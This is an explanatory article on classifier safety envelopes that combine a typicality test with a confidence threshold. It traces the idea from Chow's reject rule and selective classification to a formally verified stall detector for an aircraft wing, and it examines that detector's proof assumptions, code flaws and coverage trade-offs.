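# Safety envelopes that require a typical input and a confident classification before a classifier acts

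## Why one test is not enough

A safety envelope is the set of inputs on which an automated classifier may act without consulting anyone. An input must pass two tests to belong to it. The typicality test checks that the classifier's model could plausibly have produced the input. The confidence test checks that the probability of the chosen class is at least a set minimum, called the confidence threshold, which excludes inputs that fit two classes about equally well. When an input fails either test, the system abstains, which means it withholds its classification and leaves the decision to a person, another system or a default action.

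The name comes from aviation, where a flight envelope is the range of conditions in which an aircraft can fly safely. A group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York applied the term to classifiers. Cruz-Camacho, Amer and colleagues combined the two tests to detect stall on an aircraft wing in *Formal Safety Envelopes for Provably Accurate State Classification by Data-Driven Flight Models*, and had a computer check the proofs. The tests are older. Engineers were designing machines that reject doubtful inputs in the 1950s, and similar pairs of tests are now used in medicine, malware detection, emergency braking and language models.

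### Two classes on a line

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, for instance a scanned mark to one of the ten digits. Many classifiers also attach a probability to each class. One way to get that probability starts from a density for each class, a curve whose height at x shows how often the class yields values close to x. Bayes' rule turns the heights into a probability. If red and blue inputs are equally common to begin with, then

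$$P(\text{red}\mid x)=\frac{f_{\text{red}}(x)}{f_{\text{red}}(x)+f_{\text{blue}}(x)},$$

where f is the height of each curve. If one class is commoner, its height counts for proportionately more.

Cruz-Camacho and colleagues illustrate their measures with two bell curves, which also show why an envelope needs both tests. The blue curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the red curve has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Suppose the system may act only when x passes both tests. It must lie within two standard deviations of at least one mean, which is the wing study's form of the typicality test, and one class must have a probability of at least 90%.

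At x = 5, the classification is clear. The value is typical for red and very unusual for blue, and Bayes' rule gives red a probability of more than 99.99%. At x = 1.3, the value is typical for both classes, and blue's probability is only about 56%, so a system that had to choose the more likely class would be wrong about 44% of the time. At x = -10, the value is implausible for both classes, since it lies ten standard deviations from blue's mean and more than nine from red's. Bayes' rule still gives red a probability of about 99.9%, so a system with only a confidence threshold would act on it.

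| Input | Standard deviations from blue / red | More probable class | Typicality test | Confidence threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 5.0 / 1.4 | red, over 99.99% | passes | passes | acts: red |
| x = 1.3 | 1.3 / 1.2 | blue, 56% | passes | **stops** | abstains |
| x = -7.7 | 7.7 / 7.6 | red, 53% | **stops** | **stops** | abstains |
| x = -10 | 10.0 / 9.3 | red, 99.9% | **stops** | passes | abstains |

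The trouble at x = -10 comes from the division in Bayes' rule, which keeps only the ratio of the two curves' heights. The blue curve's height there is about 7.7 × 10⁻²³ and the red curve's is about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰. Both are practically zero, but red's is 700 times greater. Red is higher because its curve is wider and falls away more slowly, so it lies above the blue curve below about x = -7.65, even though blue's mean is nearer. The difference in width determines which class the classifier picks that far out, but the certainty doesn't depend on it. If the curves had equal width, the classifier would pick blue at x = -10 with even greater certainty.

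Changing the thresholds does not make either test sufficient on its own. At x = -15, red's probability is within one part in a trillion of 100%, so any confidence threshold that ever lets the system act on red will accept that input. A typicality test strict enough to exclude x = 1.3 would need a limit of about 1.2 standard deviations. It would then reject more than one in eight of the inputs the two curves produce and still accept x = 1.35, where the two classes' probabilities are closer to equal.

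The confidence threshold also stops the input at -7.7, but only because it happens to fall near the point where the curves cross. Dalitz (2009) calls such rejections "a mere random side effect" in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, a survey written for document recognition.

The 99.9% is calculated correctly. If an input of -10 came from one of these two classes, red would be the likelier source by 700 to one. But red yields a value that low less than once in 10²⁰ draws, and sensors break far more often. Dalitz argues that refusing strange inputs requires a different kind of rule from choosing among known classes. Bayes' rule can't weigh a third class, "unknown", against the others, because nobody can estimate its density from training data, which by definition contains no examples of it. One of Dalitz's examples is a broken symbol in a Greek chant book of 1847.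 The software classifies each fragment separately, and a fragment's class probabilities must add up to one, so none is left for the possibility that it is half a character.

### Neural networks far from their data

Like simple bell-curve models, a very common kind of modern classifier can be highly confident about inputs far from its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on positive signals and replaces negative ones with zero. The network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every class's score changes at a constant rate along any straight line. An input that moves away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the scores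 grow at different rates, so the gap between the top score and the others widens without limit, and the softmax (the formula that converts scores into probabilities) gives the leading class a probability that approaches 100%.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical rates of change in a region. Hein and colleagues point out that, as a result, neither rescaling the scores nor refusing low-confidence inputs will catch these cases. The result does not carry over directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image cannot move infinitely far away. It also depends on the architecture. Networks built from bell-shaped bumps around the training examples approach equal probabilities for all classes as the input moves farther away, so a confidence threshold would reject some of the atypical inputs that the typicality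 test is meant to catch.

A later proposal gives the network the extra class that Dalitz thought nobody could estimate. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this addition prevents arbitrarily high confidence, and that in ReLU networks the extra class comes to dominate the original ones far from the training data. An input at a moderate distance could still be classified confidently, and a separate check on typicality remains the more direct safeguard.

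### Chow's rule for uncertain cases

The confidence threshold goes back to C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, and the problem of reading magnetic-ink numerals on cheques. Worn print and electrical noise could leave a signal between two digits. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957; reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977) added "reject" to the machine's possible decisions and worked out when the machine should choose it. Each character has a channel that multiplies the character's frequency by the probability density of the observed signal for that character. A reject channel multiplies the sum of these products by a constant between 0 and 1. The machine chooses the decision with the largest output, so it names a character only when that character's probability given the signal is at least as high as the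 constant. No other rule makes fewer errors for the same share of rejects.

Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970, also in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*) examines the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Its rule rejects an input when the most probable class has a probability below 1 - t, so 1 - t is the confidence threshold. Among the inputs that the machine accepts, the expected share of mistakes is at most t. The number t also determines how many more inputs must be rejected to avoid one more error. At a threshold of 90%, a slight increase removes about one error for every ten inputs newly rejected, and the machine would have classified the other nine correctly. The best threshold therefore depends on how bad a rejection is compared with an error. If a correct answer does no harm and a rejection is a tenth as bad as an error, the best threshold is 90%.

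Chow also showed that, because t fixes the chance of error at the margin, one can compute the overall error rate from the curve of rejection rates alone, without checking the machine's answers for mistakes.

All this assumes that the classifier has the true probabilities, but in practice it has estimates. The guarantees hold only as far as those estimates are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the classifications given 90% are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class to get a better trade-off between errors and rejections. Good calibration does not protect against an input like x = -10, because it describes averages over the inputs that usually arrive. The probabilities from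 the blue and red curves are perfectly calibrated for inputs drawn from those curves, but they are unreliable for readings from a broken sensor.

### Distance as a separate reason to refuse

Chow assumed that the list of classes was complete, so the only reason to refuse an input was doubt about which class it belonged to. Dubuisson and Masson dropped that assumption in 1993. According to Dalitz, they named Chow's kind of refusal ambiguity rejection and added distance rejection, the refusal of an input that lies too far from the training examples to belong to any known class. They measured the average distance from the input to its nearest few training examples. Unlike a probability, a distance has no fixed scale, so the designer has to find a sensible cut-off for each problem. But because the distance is not calculated from the class probabilities, it can show that an input is far from the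 data when they do not.

Ambiguity and novelty also have different causes. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, attributes ambiguity to classes that overlap in the measured features, or to a chosen family of models that cannot represent the true boundary between them. More training data fixes neither problem. A thousand more readings at x = 1.3 would leave the odds there at 56 to 44, though a second sensor might separate the classes. Novelty comes from situations missing from the training set, inputs built to deceive the classifier, faulty sensors, and gradual change in the world after training. New examples can help with several of these, which is a practical reason to record which test an input failed.

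The distinction also affects how engineers build the system. As Hendrickx and colleagues explain, a check for novelty needs only the input and the training data, so it can sit in front of any existing classifier as a filter. A check for ambiguity needs the classifier's output and can be no better than the confidence measure it relies on. A model whose form doesn't fit the data may assign high confidence to the very inputs it misclassifies. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still sorts refusals into ambiguity and novelty.

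### What abstaining buys

A classifier that refuses everything never errs, so an error rate means little without the share of inputs behind it. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the pair of measures a general definition. Let g(x) be 1 where the system acts and 0 where it abstains, and let ℓ be 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. Then

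$$\text{coverage}=E[g(X)],\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{E[\ell\cdot g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}.$$

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system acts, and selective risk is the share of wrong classifications among those inputs.

The blue and red curves illustrate the trade-off between selective risk and coverage when the system applies only the confidence threshold and inputs come from the two curves in equal numbers, with none from outside. A system that always acts is wrong 10.4% of the time. A threshold of 90% reduces the selective risk to 2.7% at a coverage of 67%. A threshold of 99% reduces the risk to about 0.2%, but coverage drops to 25%, and the lost coverage is almost entirely on blue inputs. Because red's wide curve extends underneath blue's, blue's probability never rises above 99.3%, and the system acts on fewer than 4% of blue inputs at this threshold.

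Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible rule gives the risk-coverage curve. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted reject mechanisms to particular kinds of classifier and reported the results. El-Yaniv and Wiener asked which combinations of risk and coverage could be reached with a given amount of training data, and which no method could reach. The curve runs from ordinary classification, which has full coverage, to zero risk. They studied how much coverage is possible at zero risk in the noise-free case, where some rule in the chosen family classifies every input correctly.

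For that case, they keep every rule that agrees with all the training examples and act only where these rules are unanimous. Since the correct rule is among them, a unanimous answer cannot be wrong, and no other zero-risk method covers more inputs. With a finite list of candidate rules, the guaranteed maximum share of refusals is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. With an infinite family, the guarantee can vanish. For linear boundaries, some input distributions force a zero-risk system to refuse everything, though mixtures of bell curves do not. In this setting, the best way to decide when to act is not a cut-off on a confidence score. This does not contradict Chow, who assumed known probabilities and overlapping classes. Where classes overlap, as blue and red do, a system cannot reach zero risk and still act on a useful share of inputs.

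Later work used the curve to set requirements for a classifier. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts Chow's approach, which assigns a penalty to each rejection, with one that sets a limit on selective risk and maximizes coverage within it. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, had already applied such a limit to trained networks. The user chooses a risk level, and the method rejects as many inputs as necessary to stay within it with high probability.

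Both measures are averages over the distribution of inputs the evaluator chooses, which matters especially for the typicality test. In the blue and red example, again counting only inputs from the two curves, adding the two-standard-deviation test to the 90% threshold lowers coverage from 67% to 64%. Selective risk rises slightly, from 2.7% to 2.8%, because the inputs lost at the edges were mostly easy ones. The reason to use the typicality test is to reject inputs like x = -10, which affect neither figure unless the evaluator includes them in the sample. A designer who looked only at these figures would leave the test out.

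## Detecting stall on an aircraft wing with two proved tests

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Some aircraft have software that corrects for this automatically, but it depends on accurate sensor readings. Paul, Cruz and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 Max 8 crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, in *Formal Verification of Safety-Critical Aerospace Systems*. In both crashes, failing sensors sent false data to a program designed to prevent stalls. The Rensselaer group developed its safety envelopes with such failures in mind.

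### From one parameter to two

*Towards proving runtime properties of data-driven systems using safety envelopes* (Breese, Kopsaftopoulos and Varela, 2019) introduced the formal safety envelope as a way of organizing proofs about software. A proof that a program behaves correctly holds only under its assumptions, and an aircraft may fly into conditions where those assumptions fail. The envelope is the set of conditions under which the proof holds, and a small program called a monitor checks in flight whether the aircraft is still within them. The paper's example is a partly verified stall detector that reads sensors on a wing. Its single parameter, z, sets how far a reading may lie from the model's prediction.

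In *Towards Provably Correct Probabilistic Flight Systems* (2020), Cruz-Camacho, Paul and colleagues added a second parameter, τ, for the certainty of the classification. The group calls the typicality test z-predictability and the confidence threshold τ-confidence. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues published the full account in the *Journal of Aerospace Information Systems* in 2023, extending both tests to several sensors and proposing ways to measure an envelope's quality.

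### The wing in the wind tunnel

The data came from a prototype wing for an uncrewed aircraft, designed, built and tested at Stanford University. The composite wing is 86 centimetres long and carries 32 piezoelectric sensors, small discs that produce a voltage when the wing's skin flexes. Moving air makes the wing vibrate, and the vibration changes with the airspeed and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air.

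The engineers set the wing at each whole angle from 0 to 18 degrees and ran the tunnel at each whole airspeed from 9 to 22 metres per second. That gives 19 × 14 = 266 combinations, or flight states. In each they recorded 91 seconds of vibration at 1,000 samples a second, filtered out frequencies above 80 hertz, and divided the recording into one-second windows. For each window they computed the signal energy, which is the squared voltage added up over the second:

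$$x=\int_{0}^{1} V(t)^2\,dt.$$

Each flight state therefore yields about 90 values of x. The engineers modeled each state as a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of these values. The finished model is a list of these distributions, each labeled "stall" or "no stall".

The labels came from a computer simulation of the airflow, which showed which states would stall, and from a load cell at the base of the wing, which measured a loss of lift in the same states in the tunnel. This matters for the test of the method because the labels were decided without the vibration data used to predict them.

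The description of the grid doesn't quite match the models built from it. One of the main examples in the 2023 article uses an airspeed of 6 metres per second, which is below the grid's lowest value. The examples do fit the airspeeds listed in the 2020 paper, which are 6, 8 and every whole number from 10 to 22.

### Is the reading typical of any flight state?

Write μ for the mean of a flight state θ and σ for its standard deviation. A reading x is z-predictable if the model contains at least one state for which

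$$\mu_\theta - z\sigma_\theta < x < \mu_\theta + z\sigma_\theta .$$

Each interval contains about 95% of its state's readings at z = 2 and about 99.7% at z = 3. The test accepts a reading that falls in any of the intervals, so a reading that is unusual for one state often passes because it is ordinary for another.

The union can have holes. The tunnel data cover only whole degrees, so an aircraft flying at 7.5 degrees might produce a reading that falls between the intervals for 7 and 8 and fails although nothing is wrong. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues filled the holes with artificial states. They drew 100 extra bell curves using Gaussian process regression, which interpolates between measured points and estimates the spread around them. With enough extra curves, the accepted region becomes a single interval. This repair assumes that the tunnel would have produced the interpolated curves, and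 the authors warn that such models easily overfit.

With several sensors, a reading is a list of numbers, and distance needs a definition that allows for sensors that rise and fall together. The group uses the Mahalanobis distance. If Σ is the state's covariance matrix, which records how much each sensor varies and how each pair varies jointly, the test becomes

$$\sqrt{(\mu_\theta-x)^{T}\,\Sigma_\theta^{-1}\,(\mu_\theta-x)}\;<\;z .$$

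For one sensor, this distance is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. For two, the accepted region around each state is an ellipse, which is long and thin if the sensors are strongly correlated. Suppose two sensors have a correlation of 0.9. A reading 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both has a distance of about 1.5 and passes at z = 2. A reading 1.5 above on one and 1.5 below on the other has a distance of about 6.7 and fails, although each value would pass on its own.

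That makes correlated sensors useful for catching a broken one, because its readings disagree with its neighbour's. The fault can still be missed if the mismatched readings happen to fit another flight state. In their two-sensor example, Cruz-Camacho and colleagues chose sensors with little correlation because the ellipses were easier to see, and reported that other pairs gave similar results on their measures. Those measures assume working sensors, so they would not show whether correlated sensors make faults easier to catch.

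A value of z chosen for one sensor also can't be reused for several. At z = 2, the interval for one sensor holds 95% of a state's readings, but the ellipse for two holds 86%, and the region for eight would hold only 14%. When a reading contains more numbers, some combination of them is more likely to stray from the average, so z has to be larger to hold the same share of readings.

### Is it stall?

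The second test needs the probability of stall given the reading. The group assumes that every flight state is equally likely beforehand. Bayes' rule then reduces to adding up the heights of the curves at x, with f standing for the height:

$$P(\text{stall}\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{\theta\ \text{in stall}} f_\theta(x)}{\sum_{\text{all }\theta} f_\theta(x)} .$$

The classifier answers "stall" if this probability is at least τ, "no stall" if one minus the probability is at least τ, and "uncertain" otherwise. A classification is τ-confident if it is "stall" or "no stall". τ must exceed 0.5 so that both answers can never qualify at once. It may equal 1, but then no reading would qualify, because normal curves never reach zero.

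An invented model with four states shows the arithmetic. The reading is 4.

| State | Label | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance of the reading, in standard deviations | Height of the curve at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no stall | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.0003 |
| B | no stall | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.108 |
| C | stall | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.242 |
| D | stall | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0.004 |

The reading passes the typicality test at z = 2 because it lies one standard deviation from the mean of state C. The heights of the two stall curves add up to 0.246 and those of all four curves to 0.355, so the probability of stall is 69%. This is below the threshold of τ = 90%, so the result is "uncertain" and the system abstains. A reading of 5 would give "stall" with a probability of 99.9%, and a reading of 2.5 would give "no stall" with a probability of 98%.

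At a reading of 9.5, the probability of stall is practically 100%, but the reading fails the typicality test because it lies 2.5 standard deviations above the highest mean in the model. A loose wire could cause such a reading, and so could a deeper stall than any produced in the wind tunnel. The classifier abstains in both cases, so the outcome depends largely on how the rest of the aircraft responds.

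A reading can fall within the safety envelope because it is typical of one state, even if the classifier gives it the label of another. For example, suppose the stall state has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the no-stall state has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2. At z = 2, a reading of 4.21 is too far from the stall mean to pass, but it passes because it is 1.9 standard deviations from the no-stall mean. The classifier still outputs "stall", with a probability of 93%, because the stall curve is much taller. If the model is right, the 93% is correct and no harm follows. A cautious designer could still require the reading to be typical of a state with the same label as the classifier's output, with little downside.

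### One reading at two airspeeds

On the real wing, the same signal energy can indicate stall at one airspeed and no stall at another. Stalled states lie towards the high end of the readings at both 6 and 20 metres per second, but the readings run up to about 2 at the slower airspeed and about 10 at the faster one. A reading of 1 is therefore high at 6 metres per second and low at 20.

Suppose a sensor delivers that reading and the monitor also receives the airspeed. The monitor then compares the reading only with the bell curves for that speed. At 6 metres per second, the reading falls inside the interval of at least one curve and the stall curves account for nearly all of the total height, so the monitor reports "stall". At 20 metres per second, the reading again looks typical, but the no-stall curves dominate, so the monitor reports "no stall".

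Without the airspeed, the monitor must add up the curves for all speeds. Slow stalled flight and fast normal flight both produce readings near 1, so neither label reaches the threshold there. With z = 2 and τ = 99%, the combined envelope contains no readings between about 1 and 12, and the monitor returns "uncertain" in that range. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues had already concluded in 2020 that one reading from one sensor cannot settle whether a wing has stalled. Even with the settings that score best on the group's own quality measure, coverage is about 74% without the airspeed, compared with more than 99% at a known 6 metres per second.

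So the method depends on a reliable airspeed. Paul and colleagues present it as a way to detect stall without the usual air-pressure, angle-of-attack or gyroscopic sensors, but aircraft ordinarily get their airspeed from the air-pressure sensors. If those fail and report 20 when the true speed is 6, the monitor will load the wrong curves, classify the reading as typical, and output "no stall" with high confidence during a stall, so neither test will catch the error. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues list Air France flight 447 among the accidents that began with a sensor failure, and the sensors that failed on that flight measured airspeed. Using the all-speeds model avoids this danger but makes the monitor abstain much more often.

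### The four theorems

The group wrote its definitions in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant. A programmer can state a property of a program as a type, then write a proof that Agda checks. The 2023 article presents four theorems proved this way.

1. For a single sensor, a Mahalanobis distance below z is the same condition as the interval given above.
2. A reading is z-predictable exactly when the interval of at least one flight state contains it.
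3. A classification is τ-confident exactly when the probability of the chosen class, given the reading, is at least τ.
4. A reading belongs to the safety envelope exactly when it is both z-predictable and τ-confident.

The 2020 paper had earlier versions of the last three. Mathematically, all four nearly restate the definitions, but they are worth proving because the definitions exist in Agda both as a program and as a mathematical statement. The program runs through the list of states, compares numbers and returns true or false. The statement says that a suitable state exists. Theorem 2 proves that the program returns true exactly when the statement holds. If the programmer had skipped the last state in the list, or typed a plus for a minus in one of the limits, the proof would have failed. The proof excludes such mistakes for every reading, whereas ordinary testing can check only a finite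 number of readings.

None of the theorems covers how often the detector is right about a wing, although the article's title describes the classification as "provably accurate". The closest result to an accuracy guarantee comes from combining Theorem 3 with Chow's limit on the share of errors. That limit holds only if the model's probabilities are the true ones, and the group did not check the limit by computer.

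### What the proofs take for granted

Some of the assumptions are in the proofs themselves. Users of other proof assistants have spent years building up the real numbers and probability theory from first principles. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues instead worked from the top down and assumed those foundations. In their code, which the supplement prints in full, they assume the real numbers and the rules for calculating with them. They also assume that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and that the probabilities of stall and no stall add up to 1. A comment beside the last assumption reads "Find out how to prove this!" The probability file is also missing some proofs, including one that a bell curve's height is never negative.

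These facts are all true, so assuming them carries little risk. But two other assumed rules are false as written. They let the proof of Theorem 1 multiply both sides of an inequality by a divisor without checking that the divisor is positive, and a negative divisor should reverse the inequality. The divisor here is a standard deviation, which is always positive in practice, so the theorem is sound for any real wing. The code does not enforce this condition, however, because the line requiring a positive standard deviation is commented out. A comment above the two rules calls them "Dangerous definitions, but necessary!", so the programmers were aware of some danger.

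The supplement's code for two sensors contains an error that the proof checker could not catch, because Theorem 1 covers only one sensor. The diagonal of a covariance matrix should contain the variances, but the code puts the standard deviations there without squaring them. It makes the matching mistake in the inverse matrix used to compute the Mahalanobis distance. The monitor that the group generated handles a single sensor and does not use this code.

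Other assumptions concern the wing and its surroundings, and no proof assistant could discharge them.

The first assumption is that the readings in each state follow a normal distribution. Earlier work on the same wing found that they did, and most of them may well do so. The typicality test, however, depends on the tails. Among 91 readings from a perfect normal distribution, the chance of seeing even one beyond three standard deviations is only about one in five, and the chance of seeing one beyond four is less than one in a hundred. A recording of that length can't show whether the tails have the assumed shape. A limit of three or four standard deviations is still a usable cut-off, but the 99.7% attached to it is calculated from the assumed distribution rather than measured in the wind tunnel.

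The list of flight states is also incomplete. The tunnel had little turbulence, and the engineers held the angle and airspeed constant during each recording. The recordings include no gusts, ice, wing damage or transitions into a stall. The typicality test will reject a reading from one of these conditions if it falls outside every interval, but if the reading resembles a known state, the model will classify it as that state.

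Equal probabilities for all states are the least realistic assumption, because aircraft spend very little of their time stalled. Half the states in the four-state example are stalled, so the model starts with a 50% probability of stall. If the two stall states together accounted for 1% of flying time instead, the reading of 4 would go from a 69% probability of stall to a 98% probability of no stall, and the answer at τ = 90% would change from "uncertain" to "no stall". The probability of stall for the reading of 5 would drop from 99.9% to 94%. The general definition in the 2023 article allows any set of prior probabilities, and the article lists better-informed ones as future work. Choosing them takes more than counting flying hours, since a stall detector matters most when a stall is unusually likely.

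### The program that runs

Agda can translate its programs into Haskell, a general-purpose language that compiles to an ordinary executable file. The group generated 1,160 lines of Haskell from 980 lines of Agda, and wrote about 130 more by hand to feed in the data and print the results. The finished monitor takes in a stream of signal energies and prints true or false for each. The group designed it to sit beside the control system and alert the operator or inform the controller, without giving commands to the aircraft. The group suggests that it could also help decide when a simpler back-up controller should take over.

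The true or false result refers to z-predictability alone. The Agda code defines τ-confidence and proves results about it, but the 2020 and 2023 papers both describe a generated monitor that checks only whether a reading is typical. The code in the supplement suggests a reason. Agda's assumed real numbers cannot run on a computer, so each operation needs an equivalent in floating point, the rounded arithmetic of ordinary processors. The programmers supplied one for the simple comparison in the typicality test but not for the classifier's comparisons, which return a proof along with their answer. The program that runs is therefore closer to the one-parameter envelope of 2019 than to the one in the definitions, and it will pass a reading that fits stall and no stall equally well.

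Replacing real numbers with floating-point ones also weakens the link between proof and program. A comment in the code calls the substitution "wrong, really wrong, but useful". It hardly matters for the typicality test, because rounding can change the answer only when a reading is very close to a limit. The classifier would be more sensitive. Its code returns "uncertain" if the heights of all the curves add up to zero, which never happens with exact normal curves. In standard floating-point arithmetic, it happens about 39 standard deviations from the nearest mean, where the heights become too small to represent. A running version would therefore return "uncertain" for some extreme readings that the proved version would classify with confidence. This discrepancy errs on the side of caution, but the theorems don't guarantee that others would. As future work, the group proposed exact arithmetic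 in 2020 and, in 2023, a search for all sources of numerical instability.

The handwritten part of the program has not been proved correct either. It stores the means and standard deviations as plain lists of numbers and picks the airspeed by its position in the list, so a wrong position would load the wrong curves. It also sets z to 4. In 2020 the group recommended values from 2 to 6, but the 2023 article advises against anything above 3, because rare readings fall inside such a wide interval and count as ordinary.

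### A broken sensor with believable readings

Cruz-Camacho and colleagues introduce the typicality test with the example of a sensor that fails in mid-flight while the control system keeps using its readings. The test catches such a failure if the sensor's output matches no known flight state. But a sensor stuck at a value typical of normal flight will pass the test. It will also pass the confidence threshold, because the classifier recognizes typical no-stall readings best. The pilot would then receive a confident "no stall" even if the wing were stalling.

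Examining several readings together might help detect a stuck sensor, since its signal doesn't fluctuate as a working sensor's does. The supplement contains a second mode for the monitor that examines ten readings at a time. It checks that their average lies near some state's mean and that their spread around that mean is neither too small nor too large for the state. But with the settings in the code, the lower limit on the spread is below zero, so ten identical readings within one and a half standard deviations of a state's mean pass the check. A longer sample would raise the limit above zero, but a sensor stuck one standard deviation from the mean would still pass, because the code measures spread from the state's mean rather than from the sample's own average.

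Comparing sensors with one another is a more promising defence, because testing a single reading cannot show whether its sensor is working. The authors' next step is to correct faulty inputs this way where several sensors measure the same thing or where one quantity can be calculated from others.

### Later work by the group

Paul, Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Formal Correctness Envelopes for Dynamic Data-Driven Aerospace Systems*, extended the idea beyond stall to any property of an aircraft system whose proof depends on measurable conditions. A monitor would track which guarantees hold at each moment and how much confidence to place in them, and the aircraft could adapt to keep them valid.

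Paul and colleagues later presented the stall envelope alongside a detector of rotor failures on a hexacopter, a drone with six rotors. They simulated sudden failures in forward flight under light, moderate and severe turbulence. When the front rotor failed, the drone pitched down with little change in roll, and when a side rotor failed, both pitch and roll changed. The detector compares roll, pitch and yaw with their normal ranges, taken from 99% confidence intervals, and identifies the failed rotor from the pattern of departures. The stall monitor abstains when a reading is unusual, but the rotor detector uses unusual readings as evidence of a specific fault. It can do so because the researchers knew from the mechanics of the drone what each failure should look like.

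The same article describes a library of reusable proofs in Athena, another proof assistant, which the group was extending to stall and fault detection. The library could eventually replace some assumptions in the Agda code with proofs. The group's list, *Publications about 'Safety envelopes'*, was last updated in November 2025 and contains four works. The 2023 article is the newest, so the list includes no later paper in which the confidence test runs alongside the typicality test.

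## What the wing's envelope costs in coverage

Shrinking an envelope can make it safer, but the monitor then abstains more often. Cruz-Camacho and colleagues measure this tradeoff with coverage, accuracy, error and selective risk. Accuracy is the share of all readings that fall inside the envelope and get the right label, and error is the share that fall inside and get the wrong one. The two add up to coverage. This meaning of accuracy is unusual because the total includes readings on which the monitor abstains. A monitor that acts on half its readings and labels them all correctly has an accuracy of only 50%. Selective risk is error divided by coverage.

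The fourth measure, quality, combines accuracy and error in one number:

$$\text{quality}=\text{accuracy}\times(1-\text{error})^{w}.$$

The weight w sets how heavily errors count. The group chose w = 10, so an error of 1% lowers quality by about a tenth.

The group calculated these figures from the areas under the model's own bell curves, treating all flight states as equally common. The figures therefore describe a wing that behaves exactly as the model predicts, with no readings from outside the model. Machine-learning researchers usually obtain such figures by running a classifier on recorded data and counting its mistakes.

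### One sensor and two

For one sensor, the group searched a grid for the values of z and τ that gave the highest quality. For two sensors, it used round values without searching and estimated the measures by random simulation. The selective risks below follow from the published errors and coverages.

| Airspeed | Sensors | τ | Coverage | Error | Selective risk | 1 − τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
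| 6 m/s | one | 0.908 | 99.5% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 9.2% |
| 20 m/s | one | 0.897 | 93.8% | 0.88% | 0.94% | 10.3% |
| unknown | one | 0.865 | 73.6% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 13.5% |
| 6 m/s | two | 0.99 | 99.6% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 20 m/s | two | 0.99 | 91.8% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 1% |
| unknown | two | 0.90 | 80.0% | 0.99% | 1.2% | 10% |

When the airspeed is known to be 6 metres per second, the envelope hardly reduces coverage. At 20 metres per second, the monitor abstains on about one reading in sixteen. With the threshold τ at 0.5, it would act on almost every reading, labelling 97.6% correctly and at most 2.4% wrongly. The tuned threshold cuts the error to 0.88% but also lowers the share of all readings labelled correctly to 92.9%, so at least three in four of the readings it abstains on would have been labelled correctly. Without the airspeed, the monitor abstains on more than a quarter of readings,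 and its selective risk is still nearly five times the figure at 20 metres per second.

The τ of 0.865 in the third row is approximate. It comes from a search that went no higher than z = 0.45 and found a best quality of 48.9%. The envelope the group then reports has a quality of 50.0%, so its settings must have differed slightly, probably with a larger z.

A second sensor helps most when the airspeed is unknown. Coverage rises from 73.6% to 80.0% and selective risk falls from 4.5% to 1.2%, even though the threshold τ is a little stricter. Slow stalled flight and fast normal flight can produce similar readings at one sensor, but are less likely to do so at two points on the wing. At 20 metres per second, selective risk falls from 0.94% to 0.05%. It is unclear how much of this is due to the second sensor, because τ also rises from about 0.9 to 0.99, and a stricter threshold would have lowered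 the risk with one sensor too.

The artificial flight states that fill the gaps between whole degrees also raise coverage, from 65.5% to 81.5% at 14 metres per second with z = 0.3 and τ = 0.9. Error rises from 0.20% to 0.49%, so selective risk rises from 0.31% to 0.60%. At 17 metres per second, coverage rises from 66.6% to 80.9% and selective risk from 0.34% to 0.46%.

Much of this gain depends on the very small z. An interval of 0.3 standard deviations on either side of the mean holds less than a quarter of a state's readings, and the rest pass only if they fall in another state's interval. At z = 2, each state's own interval holds 95% of its readings, so extra curves could add little to coverage of the measured states. The two coverages also describe different sets of readings, because the higher one includes readings from the artificial curves. The group had no recordings at 7.5 degrees,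 so it could not test whether those curves help a real wing at that angle.

### The limit that τ puts on selective risk

Write p(x) for the probability of the chosen class at reading x. If that probability is correct, the monitor's answer is wrong with probability 1 − p(x). Every reading in the envelope has p(x) of at least τ, so none has more than a 1 − τ chance of error, and neither does their average:

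$$\text{selective risk}=E\big[\,1-p(X)\;\big|\;X\text{ in the envelope}\,\big]\;\le\;1-\tau .$$

This is Chow's limit on the share of mistakes, with τ in place of 1 − t.

The last column of the table gives the limit for each envelope. With one sensor, the selective risk is about a seventieth of the limit at 6 metres per second, an eleventh at 20, and a third when the airspeed is unknown. The gap depends on how many readings have probabilities close to the threshold. At 6 metres per second, stalled and normal flight hardly overlap, and most probabilities are close to 100%. With the airspeed unknown, many more readings only just pass. The risk of misclassification equals 1 − τ only for a reading exactly at the threshold, though Cruz-Camacho and colleagues describe 1 − τ simply as the risk of misclassification.

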